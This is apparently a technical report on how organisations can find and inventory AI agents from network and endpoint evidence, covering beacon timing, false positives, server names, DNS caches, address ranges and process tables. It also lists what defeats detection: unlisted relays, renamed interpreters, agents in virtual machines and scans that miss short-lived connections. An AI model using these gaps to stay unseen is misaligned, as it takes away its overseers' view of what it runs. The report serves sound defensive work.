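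The abstract reports a balanced accuracy of 97.7%, which is the share of each model's recordings that the classifier identified correctly, averaged across the models. The detailed results give 95.67% when the classifier used all the statistics, compared with 10% for guessing. To find out which statistics mattered, the researchers tested the classifier with each group of statistics alone, then with the full set minus that group.

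| Group of statistics | Accuracy with this group alone | Accuracy without this group |
|---|---|---|
| Bursts | 94.17% | 86.33% |
| Packet sizes | 87.83% | 95.83% |
| Timing | 66.50% | 95.67% |
| Order of packets | 48.00% | 95.83% |
| Rates | 47.83% | 97.33% |
| Total volume and direction | 30.17% | 96.33% |

The timing features alone were enough to identify the right model about two times in three. Removing the timing group left accuracy at 95.67%, the same as with every group included, so it added nothing that the other groups lacked. However, some timing information remained in the burst statistics, which include how long bursts (runs of packets in one direction) last and how far apart they are.

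These timings are also measured in milliseconds within a single answer. They depend on how fast a model generates text, not on heartbeats or other schedules. A hunter who has only a connection log cannot see them.

In another part of the benchmark, teams of two to five agents worked on ten kinds of task, such as coding, research and contract analysis. The abstract reports up to 90.7% accuracy in identifying the kind of task, but the detailed results are 85.3% for teams whose members communicated directly and 86.0% for teams with a central planner. Without any statistics based on packet size or volume, accuracy was 54.0% and 58.7% respectively, still far above the 10% expected from guessing. The abstract also gives the number of runs as 2,838, while the description of the method gives 3,970. The broad finding doesn't depend on these discrepancies, but they are a reason for some caution about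 the exact percentages.

The classifiers were less accurate when the setting changed. Training on one team structure and testing on the other lowered accuracy in identifying the task from 83% to 52%. Rewording the prompts lowered accuracy in identifying the model from 93.2% to 69.5%. Doubling the number of models to 20 had less effect, and accuracy was still 92.2%.

The models ran on the researchers' own server, not in a commercial cloud as the benchmark's title suggests. The agent teams all used one small Llama model, and their traffic never left the machine. Real providers serve many customers on the same hardware, which disturbs the timing, and they may pad their packets. Padding could matter a great deal because the size of the smallest burst in an answer barely varied for a given model and took eight different values across the ten models. The researchers link this pattern to details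 of the serving software. For example, if each message contained the model's name, the length of the name would be enough to tell many models apart.

The researchers also split the traffic into separate conversations or runs before classifying it, using start and end times they already knew. On an office network, a hunter would first have to find those boundaries, and multiplexing or several programs running on one laptop could make that impossible.

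### Agents compared only with other agents

Both studies distinguish AI systems from one another, but an organisation looking for agents first has to distinguish their traffic from all other traffic. The model classifier could only choose among ten language models, so it would label a video call or a backup as one of them. AgentPrint could reject unfamiliar traffic, but the unfamiliar traffic in its test came from other GPTs on the same website. Neither study included an ordinary program that streams small packets and pauses as an agent does.

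AgentPrint's test of behaviour is probably the most useful result for finding agents, because one of its five categories was plain text, which allows a comparison between chat and tool use. The classifier mistook ten plain-text conversations for ones that sent the user to a link, and made the reverse mistake seven times, but otherwise separated most conversations well. Traffic from chat and tool use can therefore differ even when both go to the same destination and the server name cannot distinguish them. The tools ran in OpenAI's cloud, so the result may not carry over to an agent that runs commands on a laptop.

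A hunter could combine both kinds of evidence by selecting connections to model providers by name and then classifying the traffic inside them as chat or agent. The classifier would need labelled recordings from the agents employees use, and new recordings whenever a product or its model changed. The sharp drops after small changes in the benchmark suggest this work would be ongoing.

### What traffic analysis reveals about users

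The researchers built AgentPrint to demonstrate a threat to privacy. An agent's purpose is often related to the personal circumstances of its user, so identifying a disease-diagnosis agent from encrypted traffic could reveal the user's profession or illness. The researchers had a language model assess 12,432 popular GPTs, and it classified 3,184 as directly revealing something about the user's occupation, 159 about religion, and 110 about health.

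They then tried to infer a person's occupation from the set of agents that person used. The correct occupational group was among the top three guesses 73.9% of the time for 3,306 simulated users in occupations well suited to language models, and 58.9% of the time across all occupations. The simulated users may have been unusually easy to classify, because language models both generated their habits and judged which work each agent could support.

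The figure was 69.1% for 49 real people, who had ranked agents in a survey and whose traffic nobody observed. However, 33 of the 49 were managers, technologists, or clerical and service workers, so naming those three groups for everyone would have been right 67.3% of the time, only slightly below the study's result. The study is stronger evidence that traffic can identify an agent than that it can identify a person's job.

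An employer usually knows its employees' jobs, but not their health or religion. A packet classifier that identifies the agent behind a connection could expose either without decrypting anything, for instance when someone uses a medical agent during a lunch break. A connection log that records only providers' names reveals much less. Defences that protect users, such as padding, dummy packets and sending tokens in batches, would also make it harder for the employer to recognise agents by their traffic.

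## False positives from ordinary automation

A perfect beacon detector flags every program that runs on a timer, and most of these programs have nothing to do with AI. In a search for agents, those unrelated programs are false positives, even though the detector correctly identified them as beaconing. How useful timing is therefore depends on how common these programs are and what else can distinguish them from agents.

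### Programs that beacon

Even a home network has plenty of beacons. Arnaldo's *Detecting Network Beaconing with CNNs and Zeek Logs* describes a classifier trained on synthetic series of start times, half of them periodic and half random. Run on home logs from July 2023, it found devices that looked up time servers every hour, a Honeywell thermostat service that appeared every five minutes, and a browser contacting Google's list of dangerous websites. On larger sets of logs, most of the findings seemed to be legitimate beacons and only a handful looked suspicious. The classifier had learned to separate periodic from random timing, so it was correct to flag harmless periodic traffic such as the thermostat's.

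Sanders (2014), in *CSAM*, describes a stock ticker on a Google Finance page whose traffic could easily have fooled an analyst. It made a machine contact the same Google address almost exactly once a minute and transfer a similar amount of data each time. Because the connection was encrypted, Sanders suggests matching the times against proxy logs or the browser's history, or finding the process on the machine.

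Office computers add many more false positives. Mail programs check for new messages, file-sync clients check for changes, build servers poll for jobs, and monitoring tools test whether other services are running. Administrators' scripts often run on the same kind of cron schedule as Claude Code's /loop command. *Botnet detection techniques*, a guide from the security vendor Vectra AI, calls periodicity "a shortlist generator, not a verdict".

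The table gives some measured intervals, including three from the Calgary campus study.

| Traffic | Interval | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Lookups of time servers | 1 hour | Arnaldo |
| Lookups for a Honeywell thermostat | 5 minutes | Arnaldo |
| Telemetry from a network sensor | 206 seconds on average, standard deviation 108 | Arnaldo |
| Connections to a cloud log service | 108 seconds on average, standard deviation 87 | Arnaldo |
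| Stock ticker on a web page | 1 minute | Sanders |
| Skype | 9 minutes | Haffey and colleagues |
| Google Hangouts | 9 minutes | Haffey and colleagues |
| Apple push notifications | 15 minutes | Haffey and colleagues |

The cloud log service has a coefficient of variation (CV) of 0.80, compared with 0.002 for the earlier invented heartbeat and 1.40 for the working agent. Ordinary automation therefore covers much of the range between a strict timer and an agent's bursts, so a moderately irregular series is no better evidence of an agent than a regular one.

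### Shares measured on two large networks

Haffey and colleagues classified the 244,569 periodic series they found on the Calgary campus in early 2017. Peer-to-peer programs, in which users' computers contact each other directly, accounted for 48%. These programs are fairly easy to exclude from a search for agents because most use unusual ports. Only about a fifth of the series used the standard web ports, where most agents' traffic would be. The steadiest web traffic came from update checks, such as those by antivirus programs, and from regular uploads, such as backups and logs.

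The length of the period does little to distinguish agents from ordinary automation. On the campus network, the most common of the longer periods were 15, 30, 50 and 60 minutes, and 97% of all periods were under an hour. An agent that sends a heartbeat every 30 minutes would have one of these common periods.

Interruptions don't distinguish agents from ordinary automation either. Only 232 of the periodic series lasted for nearly the whole seven weeks, and 71% lasted less than an hour, because people close programs, move around and switch off their devices. An agent's coding task that stops whenever its owner shuts the laptop would look similar. The university's managed networks produced relatively few outbound periodic series, so a company that controls the software on its laptops may start with fewer false positives than a campus with many personal devices.

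In *Identifying malicious hosts involved in periodic communications*, Apruzzese, Marchetti and colleagues (2017) measured how often periodic traffic is malicious, using a week of flow records from an organisation with nearly 10,000 machines. On weekdays, these machines contacted between about 250,000 and 314,000 outside hosts a day. Roughly 3,100 of those hosts, or 1%, had periodic traffic.

The researchers then looked the hosts up on VirusTotal and counted a host as malicious if more than half of the sources there flagged it. On average, 2.7% of the periodic hosts and 0.51% of the others were malicious. Periodic hosts were therefore about five times as likely to be malicious, but more than 97% of them still did not meet that criterion. They also made up only 7% of all the malicious hosts over the week, so a search limited to periodic hosts would have missed most of the malicious ones.

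To shorten the list, the researchers grouped hosts whose traffic had similar frequency patterns. If an ordinary intrusion detector had raised an alert about one member of a group, they put the whole group on a "graylist" for analysts. This cut about 3,000 periodic hosts a day to between 31 and 127. VirusTotal confirmed between 6% and 19% of each day's list as malicious. Over the week, an analyst would have had to check about eight hosts for each confirmed one, even though the filter used much more than timing. Some of the unconfirmed hosts may have been malicious but not yet recognised by VirusTotal.

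Looking for activity outside working hours, as is commonly advised, shortens the list of candidates but leaves a lot of ordinary automation on it. On the weekend, the number of outside hosts contacted fell by about two-thirds, but the number of periodic hosts fell by only 30%, so most of the automation kept running without people.

### Base-rate arithmetic

These studies count malicious hosts, and no comparable count of agents appears to exist. A hypothetical example shows why the rarity of agents matters. Suppose an organisation has 10,000 periodic pairs, 50 of them from agents, and a detector correctly flags 90% of the agent pairs and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would produce 45 true alerts and about 498 false ones, so its precision, the share of alerts that are correct, would be about 8%.

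In general, if p is the share of pairs that are agents, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, then

precision = p·d / [p·d + (1 − p)·f]

| Detection rate | False-positive rate | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 45 | 498 | 8% |
| 100% | 5% | 50 | 498 | 9% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 45 | 50 | 47% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 25 | 50 | 33% |

Finding every agent barely improves the precision, while cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth raises it almost sixfold. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) made the same point about intruders. In its example, a small site produces a million log records a day, 20 of which belong to intrusions. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real.

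Axelsson also considered studies of power stations, paper mills and ships, which suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. By that standard, even the 47% in the table is poor. False positives are less of a burden in an inventory than in an intrusion alarm, though, because an analyst who has identified a thermostat once doesn't have to investigate it again.

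False positives can seem like less of a problem in a test than on a real network if the test contains a much larger share of positives. Li and colleagues tested whether traffic classifiers could recognise agents that were carrying out cyberattacks. Of the 209 runs in the test, 20 were malicious, so a program that called everything harmless would have been right 90.4% of the time, the same score as the weakest classifier. Deep Fingerprinting did much better. It found 17 of the 20 malicious runs and wrongly flagged two of the 189 harmless ones, so 89% of the runs it flagged were malicious. If only one run in 200 were malicious, the same error rates would reduce that figure to 29%.

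The 5% in the example is also optimistic for the methods described so far. All 10,000 pairs are periodic, so a detector that tests only for periodicity should flag nearly all of them, and its precision would be about 0.5%. Separating the agents from the rest requires something other than periodicity.

The most obvious way to narrow down the pairs is by server name. Suppose that 200 of the 10,000 pairs go to known model providers, and that these include 45 of the 50 agents. (The other five use relays that aren't on the list of providers.) Agents then make up 22.5% of the remaining pairs instead of 0.5%. With the original error rates, the detector would find about 40 agents and raise eight false alerts, a precision of 84%.

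Selecting by name removes most of the false positives, but the error rates would probably change. The other 155 pairs are chat applications, scripts that call a model, and similar programs, which are harder to tell from agents than thermostats are. If the detector wrongly flagged half of them, its precision would fall to 34%.

### The behavioural-twin argument

Canale and Soulis argue that some false positives are unavoidable for any detector that ignores names. They describe what a sensor can observe about a running program p as a pair:

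x(p) = (β(p), ι(p))

β(p) is the behaviour of program p, and ι(p) is its identity. Identity covers anything that names a piece of software or a service, such as a product name, a publisher's signature, a host name or an address range that belongs to one provider. Behaviour covers everything else, including the processes the program starts and the number, duration, timing and volume of its connections.

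Two programs a and b are behavioural twins if

β(a) = β(b) and ι(a) ≠ ι(b)

Now take a detector f whose answer depends only on β. It receives the same input for both programs, so it must give the same answer:

f(a) = f(b)

If an agent and an ordinary program produce network traffic with the same timing, a detector that relies on timing will either miss the agent or falsely flag the ordinary program. The paper calls this point trivial. Its importance depends on how many ordinary programs come close to matching an agent's timing, and the paper argues that there are many on a developer's computer.

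By this definition, the interval statistics, RITA's beacon score, the periodogram and the ranking by duration all depend only on behaviour. If a monitoring script opened connections at the same times as the half-hourly heartbeat, it would have the same CV of 0.002, median absolute deviation and peak at 30 minutes. The server name could separate the two because it belongs to identity, but no threshold on these statistics could.

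Whether two programs look alike also depends on what the sensor records. A file-sync client and an agent may leave matching lines in a connection log, with the same start times, durations and byte counts, while their individual packets look quite different. More programs therefore look alike in flow records than in packet captures.

### What the bench tested

Canale and Soulis tested the argument on one Windows laptop with 12 synthetic agents they wrote in Python, Node.js and PowerShell. Most kept a connection open to a real model service, sent a request every five seconds, and passed a harmless command to a shell each time. The requests carried an invalid key, so the service refused them and no model answered.

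Three of the nine benign workloads were twins, which ran the same scripts against two package indexes and Microsoft Graph (which gives programs access to Microsoft 365 data) instead of AI models. Five others were ordinary development jobs, such as installing a package with npm, the package manager for Node.js. The last was a script that had inherited a setting for reaching a model but didn't use it.

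The study compared its own program, Agent Detector, with two simple behavioural rules. One rule flagged an interpreter, such as Python or Node.js, if it had an open connection to port 443 and had started a shell, directly or through another process. The broader rule applied the same test to any process. Each result was the majority outcome of five runs.

| Detector | Agents found, of 12 | Benign workloads flagged, of 9 | Precision (95% confidence interval) | Recall |
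|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreter rule | 9 | 4 | 0.69 (0.39–0.91) | 0.75 |
| Any-process rule | 10 | 4 | 0.71 (0.42–0.92) | 0.83 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 1.00 (0.74–1.00) | 1.00 |

Both rules flagged all three twins and the npm installation, which downloads packages over an encrypted connection and runs their set-up scripts in a shell. They also missed the agent that used a local model and the agent that controlled a browser instead of a shell. Among the laptop's everyday software, the any-process rule flagged Claude Code, which is an agent, but also the VS Code editor and the Windows desktop shell.

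Agent Detector avoided flagging the twins because it checks whether the remote service is a known model provider. The same check made it miss an agent in a separate test, because that agent reached its model through an unlisted relay written into its code. Both behavioural rules detected the agent.

The rules in this bench used process structure and open connections but didn't measure intervals, so the results don't test beacon detection. Interval statistics would presumably have failed on the twins too, because the test was designed so that the twins copied the agents' timing exactly.

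The bench is too small to rank the detectors, according to the paper, and the confidence intervals overlap. Precision also depends heavily on the choice of workloads. Without the three twins, the interpreter rule would have had nine true alerts and one false alert, a precision of 90%. With the same error rates and only one agent among 200 programs, its precision would be below 1%. Neither figure is an estimate of precision in a real office.

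There are also reasons to be cautious about Agent Detector's perfect score. The authors corrected the program twice after seeing results from the bench, two of its detections held in only three of the five runs, and each scan ran within seconds of an agent starting. Their further experiments on expiring names and intermittent agents gave weaker results.

### Features that nobody has tested properly

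The twin argument doesn't prove that every real agent has a twin. Canale and Soulis concede that real agents and real automation differ in ways a better behavioural detector might use, such as the stream of small packets in which a model's answer arrives and the close link between the end of an answer and the agent's next command. Traffic from a package index has neither feature, because the index doesn't stream tokens or send instructions.

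Canale and Soulis couldn't have measured either feature on their test bench, because their synthetic agents received no responses from a model. The AgentPrint and ANT studies compared agents only with other agents. Canale and Soulis leave to future work a stronger test that uses real agents, real automation, and features based on timing and volume.

Such a test would need to include the difficult cases: chat applications that stream answers from the same providers, scripts that call a model on a schedule, and programs that stream something other than a model's text. It would also need a realistic proportion of agents, or at least separate error rates for agents and other traffic, so that readers could calculate the precision for their own networks. Until someone runs this test, it is unclear whether detailed packet timing can replace the server name or only supplement it.

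### Allowlists

Threat hunters usually reduce false positives by listing traffic they already understand and excluding it. *RuleAutoPilot* (2026), a system that writes detection rules from recordings of malware traffic, built such a list by running 981 harmless programs in an isolated environment and collecting the names, addresses and other patterns that recurred in their traffic. Filtering out every match removed 88.8% of the background flows in the malware recordings, but also 2.0% of the flows that mattered for security.

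If an allowlist worked equally well in the earlier example, about 1,114 of the 9,950 ordinary pairs and 49 of the 50 agents would remain. The detector with a 5% false-positive rate would then produce 44 true alerts and 56 false ones. Its precision would rise from 8% to 44%, nearly as much as if its false-positive rate had fallen to 0.5%. This assumes that the remaining programs are no harder to classify than the ones the list removed, which may be optimistic.

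An allowlist built for another purpose can easily remove the agents as well. *Information-Based Heavy Hitters for Real-Time DNS Data Exfiltration Detection and Prevention* (2023) combines three lists to find stolen data leaving through DNS lookups:

- the million most popular domains on the internet
- domains that a large share of the organisation's own machines look up
- domains that the detector flags during an initial learning period, when its operators assume that no attack is under way

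The first list would almost certainly include the main model providers, and in many companies the second would too. The third would exempt any agent already running during the learning period, which can be as short as an hour, according to the method's developers. An organisation taking an inventory wants to find exactly those agents.

An allowlist is safer if it includes only specific services that are not AI models, such as time servers and Windows Update, and excludes every model provider. Approved agents should be marked as approved in the inventory rather than put on an ignore list, where people soon stop tracking them.

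Narrow exceptions also weaken detection less than broad ones. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) discusses a detection rule that harmless programs triggered because they identified themselves to websites with the same text as a piece of malware. It suggests adding a second condition that recognises the harmless program, and excluding trusted addresses only if necessary. It also suggests limiting the rule to one alert per machine in a given period, which suits an inventory because a second alert about the same program and destination adds almost no information.

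Tuning can discard evidence about agents too. *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (Fishbein, 2026) covers about 16.9 million security alerts, of which roughly 73,000, or 0.43%, involved AI tools or agents. Of these, 94.1% were noise, meaning legitimate activity that triggered rules written before agents existed. Another 5.8% were real risks, such as agents running with permission checks switched off, and 0.02% were attacks. Automatic triage closed 81.7% of the alerts before any analyst saw them.

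Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* (2026) describes similar alerts from its software on Windows machines. Of the hits on rules that recorded agents' activity without blocking it, 34.0% were in the command-and-control category, counted by machine. Sophos attributes the pattern to agents' network calls, child processes and command lines. These are endpoint rules, so the figure doesn't show how often a beacon detector would flag an agent.

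Nearly all of these alerts are false positives for a team looking for intruders, but many are true positives for a team compiling an inventory. Fishbein recommends tuning the noisiest rules, which makes sense for intrusion detection, but the inventory team could ask for a copy of the alerts before they are closed in triage.

### Why rarity removes popular agents

RITA can lower the score of a destination that many machines contact, which helps with finding malware but makes popular model providers rank lower. A query for Microsoft's security products, published on KQL Search, is stricter. It examines a week of connections and flags an outside address only if five or fewer devices contacted it, with an average of at least 25 connections. It then checks how common the responsible program is worldwide and treats rare programs as more suspicious.

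Popular agents fail both conditions. If five employees use a coding agent, its provider's address can appear in the results, but when a sixth starts, the address drops out for all six. Providers that share addresses with unrelated websites would be even harder to find, because visitors to those sites add to the count. The program is also likely to be common, whether it is a well-known product or a home-made script running under Python.

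The loss is easy to overlook because precision can improve. Suppose that 40 of the 50 agents in the example use popular providers and ten use unusual destinations. A rarity filter that removes 90% of the ordinary pairs and all 40 popular-provider agents leaves 995 ordinary pairs and ten agents. The same detector then produces nine true alerts and about 50 false ones. Its precision rises from 8% to 15%, but it finds nine agents instead of 45.

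Looking for rare destinations is still useful for finding agents that a list of known providers would miss. A developer's private relay, or a tool server that only one team uses, has few visitors and no familiar name. A threat hunter can therefore search separately for rare destinations that are not on the list.

### Age and baselines for each machine

The age of a destination has a similar drawback. A destination that is new to an organisation is a useful warning of malware, but a large model provider stops being new after the first few weeks, so its age gives no warning when another employee installs an agent.

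Both filters work better when the hunter applies them to one machine at a time, because the provider may be old and popular across the company but new to a particular laptop. Fishbein's data included a related signal, an alert for a user's first sign-in to OpenAI. The table compares the filters on three kinds of destination. Its entries are inferred from how the filters work, and nobody has measured them for agents.

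| Filter keeps only destinations that are | New malware server | Popular model provider | One developer's relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent from a list of popular domains | Kept | Removed | Kept |
| In contact with few devices | Kept | Removed | Kept |
| New to the organisation | Kept | Removed after the first weeks | Kept at first |
| Absent from an earlier learning period | Kept | Usually removed | Removed if already in use |
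| New to this machine | Kept | Kept when someone starts using it | Kept at first |

A baseline extends the last row of the table from destinations to behaviour in general. The software learns what is normal for each computer or user and reports departures from it. Axelsson describes a known weakness: an attacker can gradually train the system to accept malicious activity as normal. An agent that runs while the software is learning can have the same effect without anyone intending it. The organisation therefore has to compare the initial baseline with its list of providers before accepting it.

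Baselines also depend on stable device identities. If a laptop gets a new internal address, all of its destinations look new, and the software may report dozens of changes that never happened. An employee who opens a provider's chat page for the first time also causes a change, although no agent is involved.

Comparing a machine's traffic with its own past probably works best on machines with a fixed job. A build server may have hundreds of beacons, so an agent on it would be hard to notice in a ranking of the whole network. But a new connection to a model provider at two o'clock every morning would be obvious against the server's own history, whether an agent or an ordinary script made it.

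## From a suspicious connection to a list of agents

A build server that contacts a model provider at two o'clock every morning is a good lead. Before adding an agent to the inventory, an analyst has to find out which program made the connection, on which machine and for whom. Connection times help little with this, so most of the work is matching the traffic to other records.

### What an entry contains

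The inventory in Microsoft's Defender security software counts each combination of user, device and agent type as one agent. If one person runs Claude Code in 15 project folders on one laptop, the inventory has one entry. A second person using Claude Code on the same laptop would add another, and so would a second laptop. The number of connections is therefore a very poor guide to the number of entries, because the 15 sessions behind a single entry can open 15 sets of connections.

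According to Microsoft's *Discover local AI agents*, each entry gives the agent's name, version and process, the device and user, the dates when Defender first detected and last updated it, and any MCP servers in its configuration. It also shows whether the agent is allowed to approve its own actions.

A connection log can supply the dates, as far back as the organisation keeps its logs. It also contains an internal address, which the analyst can match to a device by checking which machine held that address at the time. The agent's name, version, process and user have to come from other sources. Timing can also show whether the agent runs on a schedule, a useful detail that Microsoft's list lacks.

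### Server names

The server name is the easiest evidence to use when the sensor can read it. Corelight, which sells network sensors based on Zeek, uses over 100 domain-name rules to label more than 80 AI services in its logs. A provider that uses several domains appears as one service.

A useful list has to go well beyond the famous providers. Canale and Soulis's catalogue has 184 entries, of which only 50 belong to model providers. Another 29 are platforms that host open-weight models, and 25 are aggregators. Eight entries are domain names that also serve traffic unrelated to AI, such as huggingface.co, so a connection to one of them is weak evidence.

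The name of an aggregator shows that a program probably uses a model, but not which company receives the data. A private relay won't be on any list until somebody discovers it. When a company runs its own gateway, the edge sensor records the gateway as the source of everybody's calls. Encrypted Client Hello, which Rescorla and colleagues standardised, hides the server name.

### DNS records and how long they help

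If the server name is missing, the analyst can look for a DNS lookup shortly before the connection. A laptop that looks up api.openai.com and connects to the returned address a moment later has probably contacted OpenAI. This evidence is weaker when the address belongs to a content-delivery network, because the same address may also serve unrelated websites. The method fails if the program encrypts its DNS lookups.

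Canale and Soulis measured how quickly this evidence disappears from a laptop. Windows keeps recent DNS answers in a cache, and Agent Detector searches the cache for provider names that match a connection's address. The researchers started one synthetic agent each for OpenAI, Mistral, OpenRouter and Groq, which are all behind shared content-delivery networks. They ran the test three times, and each time the detector scanned every 15 seconds for six minutes while each agent held one connection open.

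All 12 agents stayed connected for the full six minutes, but after 295 seconds the detector couldn't identify the provider of any connection. Overall, it succeeded in 168 of 288 scans.

The cutoff depends on how long each provider allows its DNS answers to be cached. Answers for Mistral, OpenRouter and Groq last up to 300 seconds, and OpenAI's last up to 60. The detector recognised the OpenAI connection for 55 seconds in the first run, ten seconds in the second and not at all in the third. The time can fall well short of 60 seconds because the agent can receive an answer that another DNS cache has already held for most of its lifetime.

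These lifetimes are short for a detector that runs once an hour. If an agent keeps one connection open for an hour and the scan runs at a random moment in that hour, the scan has a one in 12 chance of identifying the provider when the answer lasts five minutes, and a one in 60 chance when it lasts one minute. Agents that reconnect often are easier to identify because they have to look up the name again. When the researchers closed each connection two seconds after a call, the detector identified the provider in 25 of the 31 scans that found an agent connected.

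The expiry is mainly a limit of the laptop's cache. A network sensor that logs DNS lookups keeps them for weeks, so an analyst can match a connection to its lookup long after the cache entry has expired. Canale and Soulis suggest that endpoint software could keep such a record too, but it would have to run continuously. Neither record solves the problem of shared addresses. If a laptop looked up a model provider and a shop at the same address within a minute, an analyst can't tell from the log which of them a later connection was for.

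A match can also be missing because of an error in the detector. An earlier version of Agent Detector missed most lookups by Python and Node.js programs because it searched the cache for the wrong type of record. Canale and Soulis first blamed a lack of administrator rights, but a scan with those rights also found nothing.

### Address ranges that belong to one provider

A few providers receive all their traffic at addresses that nobody else uses. Anthropic's *IP addresses* lists one such IPv6 range and two IPv4 ranges, 160.79.104.0/23 (512 addresses) and 153.61.224.0/22 (1,024 addresses). Matching a connection to one of these ranges requires no DNS record or readable server name, and the match doesn't expire. In Canale and Soulis's tests, a connection to Anthropic's range was enough for a medium-confidence finding, while a DNS match to a shared network gave only low confidence unless the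 program had also started a shell.

Address lists go out of date, though. Anthropic's *IP 地址*, an earlier Chinese version of the same page, lists only the smaller IPv4 range, so a rule based on it would now miss two-thirds of the IPv4 addresses. It also says that customers who reach Claude through Amazon's cloud connect to Amazon's addresses, which many unrelated services share. The ranges also include the Claude Console, which people use in a browser, so a match doesn't prove that a program made the call.

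Anthropic also lists the addresses from which it sends requests, for example when a model calls a tool on an outside MCP server. An organisation that runs such a server could search its logs for these addresses. This might reveal agents that run entirely in the provider's cloud, whose model calls never cross the office network.

### TLS client fingerprints

At the start of an encrypted connection, the client sends a list of the encryption methods and options it supports. JA3 and JA4 are two ways to condense this list into a short fingerprint. Programs that use the same encryption library in the same way usually have the same fingerprint, so the fingerprint identifies the library, not the program.

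The fingerprint of a client's handshake can separate a browser from a script, which is useful when both contact the same provider, but it can't separate a Python agent from a Python script that downloads packages. The fingerprint can also change when the client's library changes. An inspecting proxy replaces the client's handshake with its own, so a sensor beyond the proxy records the same fingerprint for every device.

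### The owning process

Windows keeps a table of open connections and the process that owns each one. Endpoint software can read this table and then find the process's user, its parent process and any commands it has started. This is the strongest evidence of identity because it connects the traffic to a particular program and person.

How much it reveals depends on the agent. On Canale and Soulis's test laptop, Claude Code left traces in all six places they examined:

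- its program file
- the shells it ran
- its connection to Anthropic
- its installed packages
- its configuration folders
- its project history

A short custom Python agent left two traces, a connection and a shell. Its process was called python.exe, like that of any other Python script.

Process names can mislead as well. One test agent ran on a copy of Node.js renamed updater.exe. Agent Detector still found it through its connection and its shell, but a rule that looked for known interpreters missed it.

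An agent inside a virtual machine or container is harder to find because its processes and connections don't appear in the host's tables. Every detector tested missed an agent in WSL 2, the virtual machine that runs Linux programs on Windows. The agent's traffic still crosses the network, often under the laptop's own address, so a connection to a model provider that no process on the laptop seems to own is a clue that an agent may be running this way.

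Address translation lets a whole office share one public address, so a sensor outside the translating router records a single source. To identify the machine behind a connection, the analyst has to place the sensor on the office's side of the router or match the connection's port and time to the router's log.

| Evidence | What it can identify | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Server name | Service | Relays, aggregators, company gateways, Encrypted Client Hello |
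| DNS lookup | Service | Shared addresses, encrypted DNS, expired cache entries |
| Dedicated address range | Provider | Models resold by cloud platforms, relays, outdated lists |
| TLS client fingerprint | Encryption library | Libraries common to many programs, updates, inspecting proxies |
| Owning process | Program and user | Virtual machines, containers, generic or renamed programs |
| Internal address | Device | Address translation, reassigned addresses |

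### Scans that miss a working agent

Endpoint software that takes periodic snapshots can miss an agent whose connections and shells are open only briefly. Canale and Soulis tested this with an agent that called Anthropic every ten seconds, closed the connection five seconds after each call and used a new, short-lived shell each time. They scanned it 40 times at random intervals of 4 to 11 seconds. The agent had an open connection during 18 of the scans, and the detector reported it in 15 of the 40, or 38% (95% confidence interval 23% to 54%). Only four scans caught the connection and a shell together, the combination that distinguishes an agent from a program that only calls a model.

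On the main test bench, the detector scanned three times at nearly the same moments in every run, and the agent's calls were just as regular. The detector found the agent if the third scan began less than about 26 seconds after the start, but missed it if the scan began up to a second later, because the connection had just closed.

The same thing could happen on a larger scale. A scan at half past every hour would miss, for months, an hourly task that runs between four and ten minutes past. Random scan times prevent this, but they can still miss rare activity. Suppose an agent like the one in the test works for a total of half an hour, scattered over an eight-hour day. Eight scans at random times would have about a 17% chance of catching it at least once. A connection log has no such gaps, so it is worth keeping even where every laptop has endpoint software.

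### Counting agents behind one address

The evidence so far concerns one connection at a time. If many agents share a source address, the analyst also has to work out how many there are. Suppose that 20 agents each wake every 30 minutes and call their models through one company gateway, and that every wake-up makes the gateway open one new connection. An edge sensor then records a contact every 90 seconds on average:

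average interval = T / n = 1,800 / 20 = 90 seconds

where T is the period of each timer and n is the number of agents. The contacts won't form a neat 90-second beacon, because the agents wake at unrelated times. If their offsets are random, the coefficient of variation (CV) of the combined intervals is typically about

CV = √[(n − 1) / (n + 1)]

| Agents, each waking every 30 minutes | Average interval | Typical CV |
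|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 minutes | 0 |
| 2 | 15 minutes | 0.58 |
| 5 | 6 minutes | 0.82 |
| 20 | 90 seconds | 0.95 |
| 100 | 18 seconds | 0.99 |

The Palm–Khintchine theorem explains why the values in the table approach 1, the CV of a Poisson process, in which contacts arrive at random. When many independent schedules merge and each contributes only a small share of the contacts, the combined stream approaches a Poisson process, whatever the individual schedules look like. The next contact nearly always comes from a different agent, whose timer is unrelated to the previous agent's. With 20 agents, 13.5% of the intervals would be longer than three minutes, the same share as for random arrivals.

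An analyst can't tell just by looking at these intervals how many agents there are or how often each one wakes. An average interval of 90 seconds could come from 20 agents that wake every half hour, from 40 that wake every hour, or from one busy agent with an irregular workload.

The theorem covers short stretches of time, and some regularity can survive over longer ones. *Theory of input spike auto- and cross-correlations and their effect* (2007), a paper on how neurons combine their inputs, points out that the sum of many independent streams is in general not a Poisson process. If N streams have the same autocorrelation, their sum's autocorrelation is N times as large but has the same shape. Twenty exact half-hourly timers would still produce a peak at 30 minutes, although its position wouldn't show how many timers there are.

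If the timers are very precise, an analyst might even be able to count the agents. The analyst could plot a week of contacts by their position within the 30-minute cycle, and each timer's contacts would form a cluster. About 18 of the 20 would be distinguishable if clusters have to be at least ten seconds apart to look separate, but only about half if they have to be a minute apart. Contacts from timers that drift would spread across the whole cycle.

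Radar engineers have a related problem, called deinterleaving, when one receiver picks up pulses from several transmitters. Early methods used histograms of the time differences between pulses, or estimated the offset of each pulse train. *Deinterleaving of Discrete Renewal Process Mixtures with Application to Electronic Support Measures* (2024) treats each pulse as a symbol and tries to group the symbols by transmitter, without knowing how many transmitters there are. The number of possible groupings grows exponentially with the number of symbols.

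This model also assumes that no two transmitters share a symbol. For agents, the obvious symbol would be the size of each request, but 20 copies of one product would probably send requests of similar sizes. If the gateway records which user or access key made each request, asking its operator for the log is much easier.

### What timing adds once the destination is known

Timing becomes more useful after the analyst has selected the connections to model providers. That selection removes thermostat traffic and update checks, leaving the analyst to work out what triggers the calls.

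One approach is to merge connections that are close together in time into runs, then count how many runs start at each minute of the hour and how many start while the screen is locked. The invented figures below cover one week. The second row is the developer's hourly coding task. One of its runs each day starts while the developer is away from the desk.

| Machine | Runs | Runs at the most common minutes | Runs with the screen locked | Likely use |
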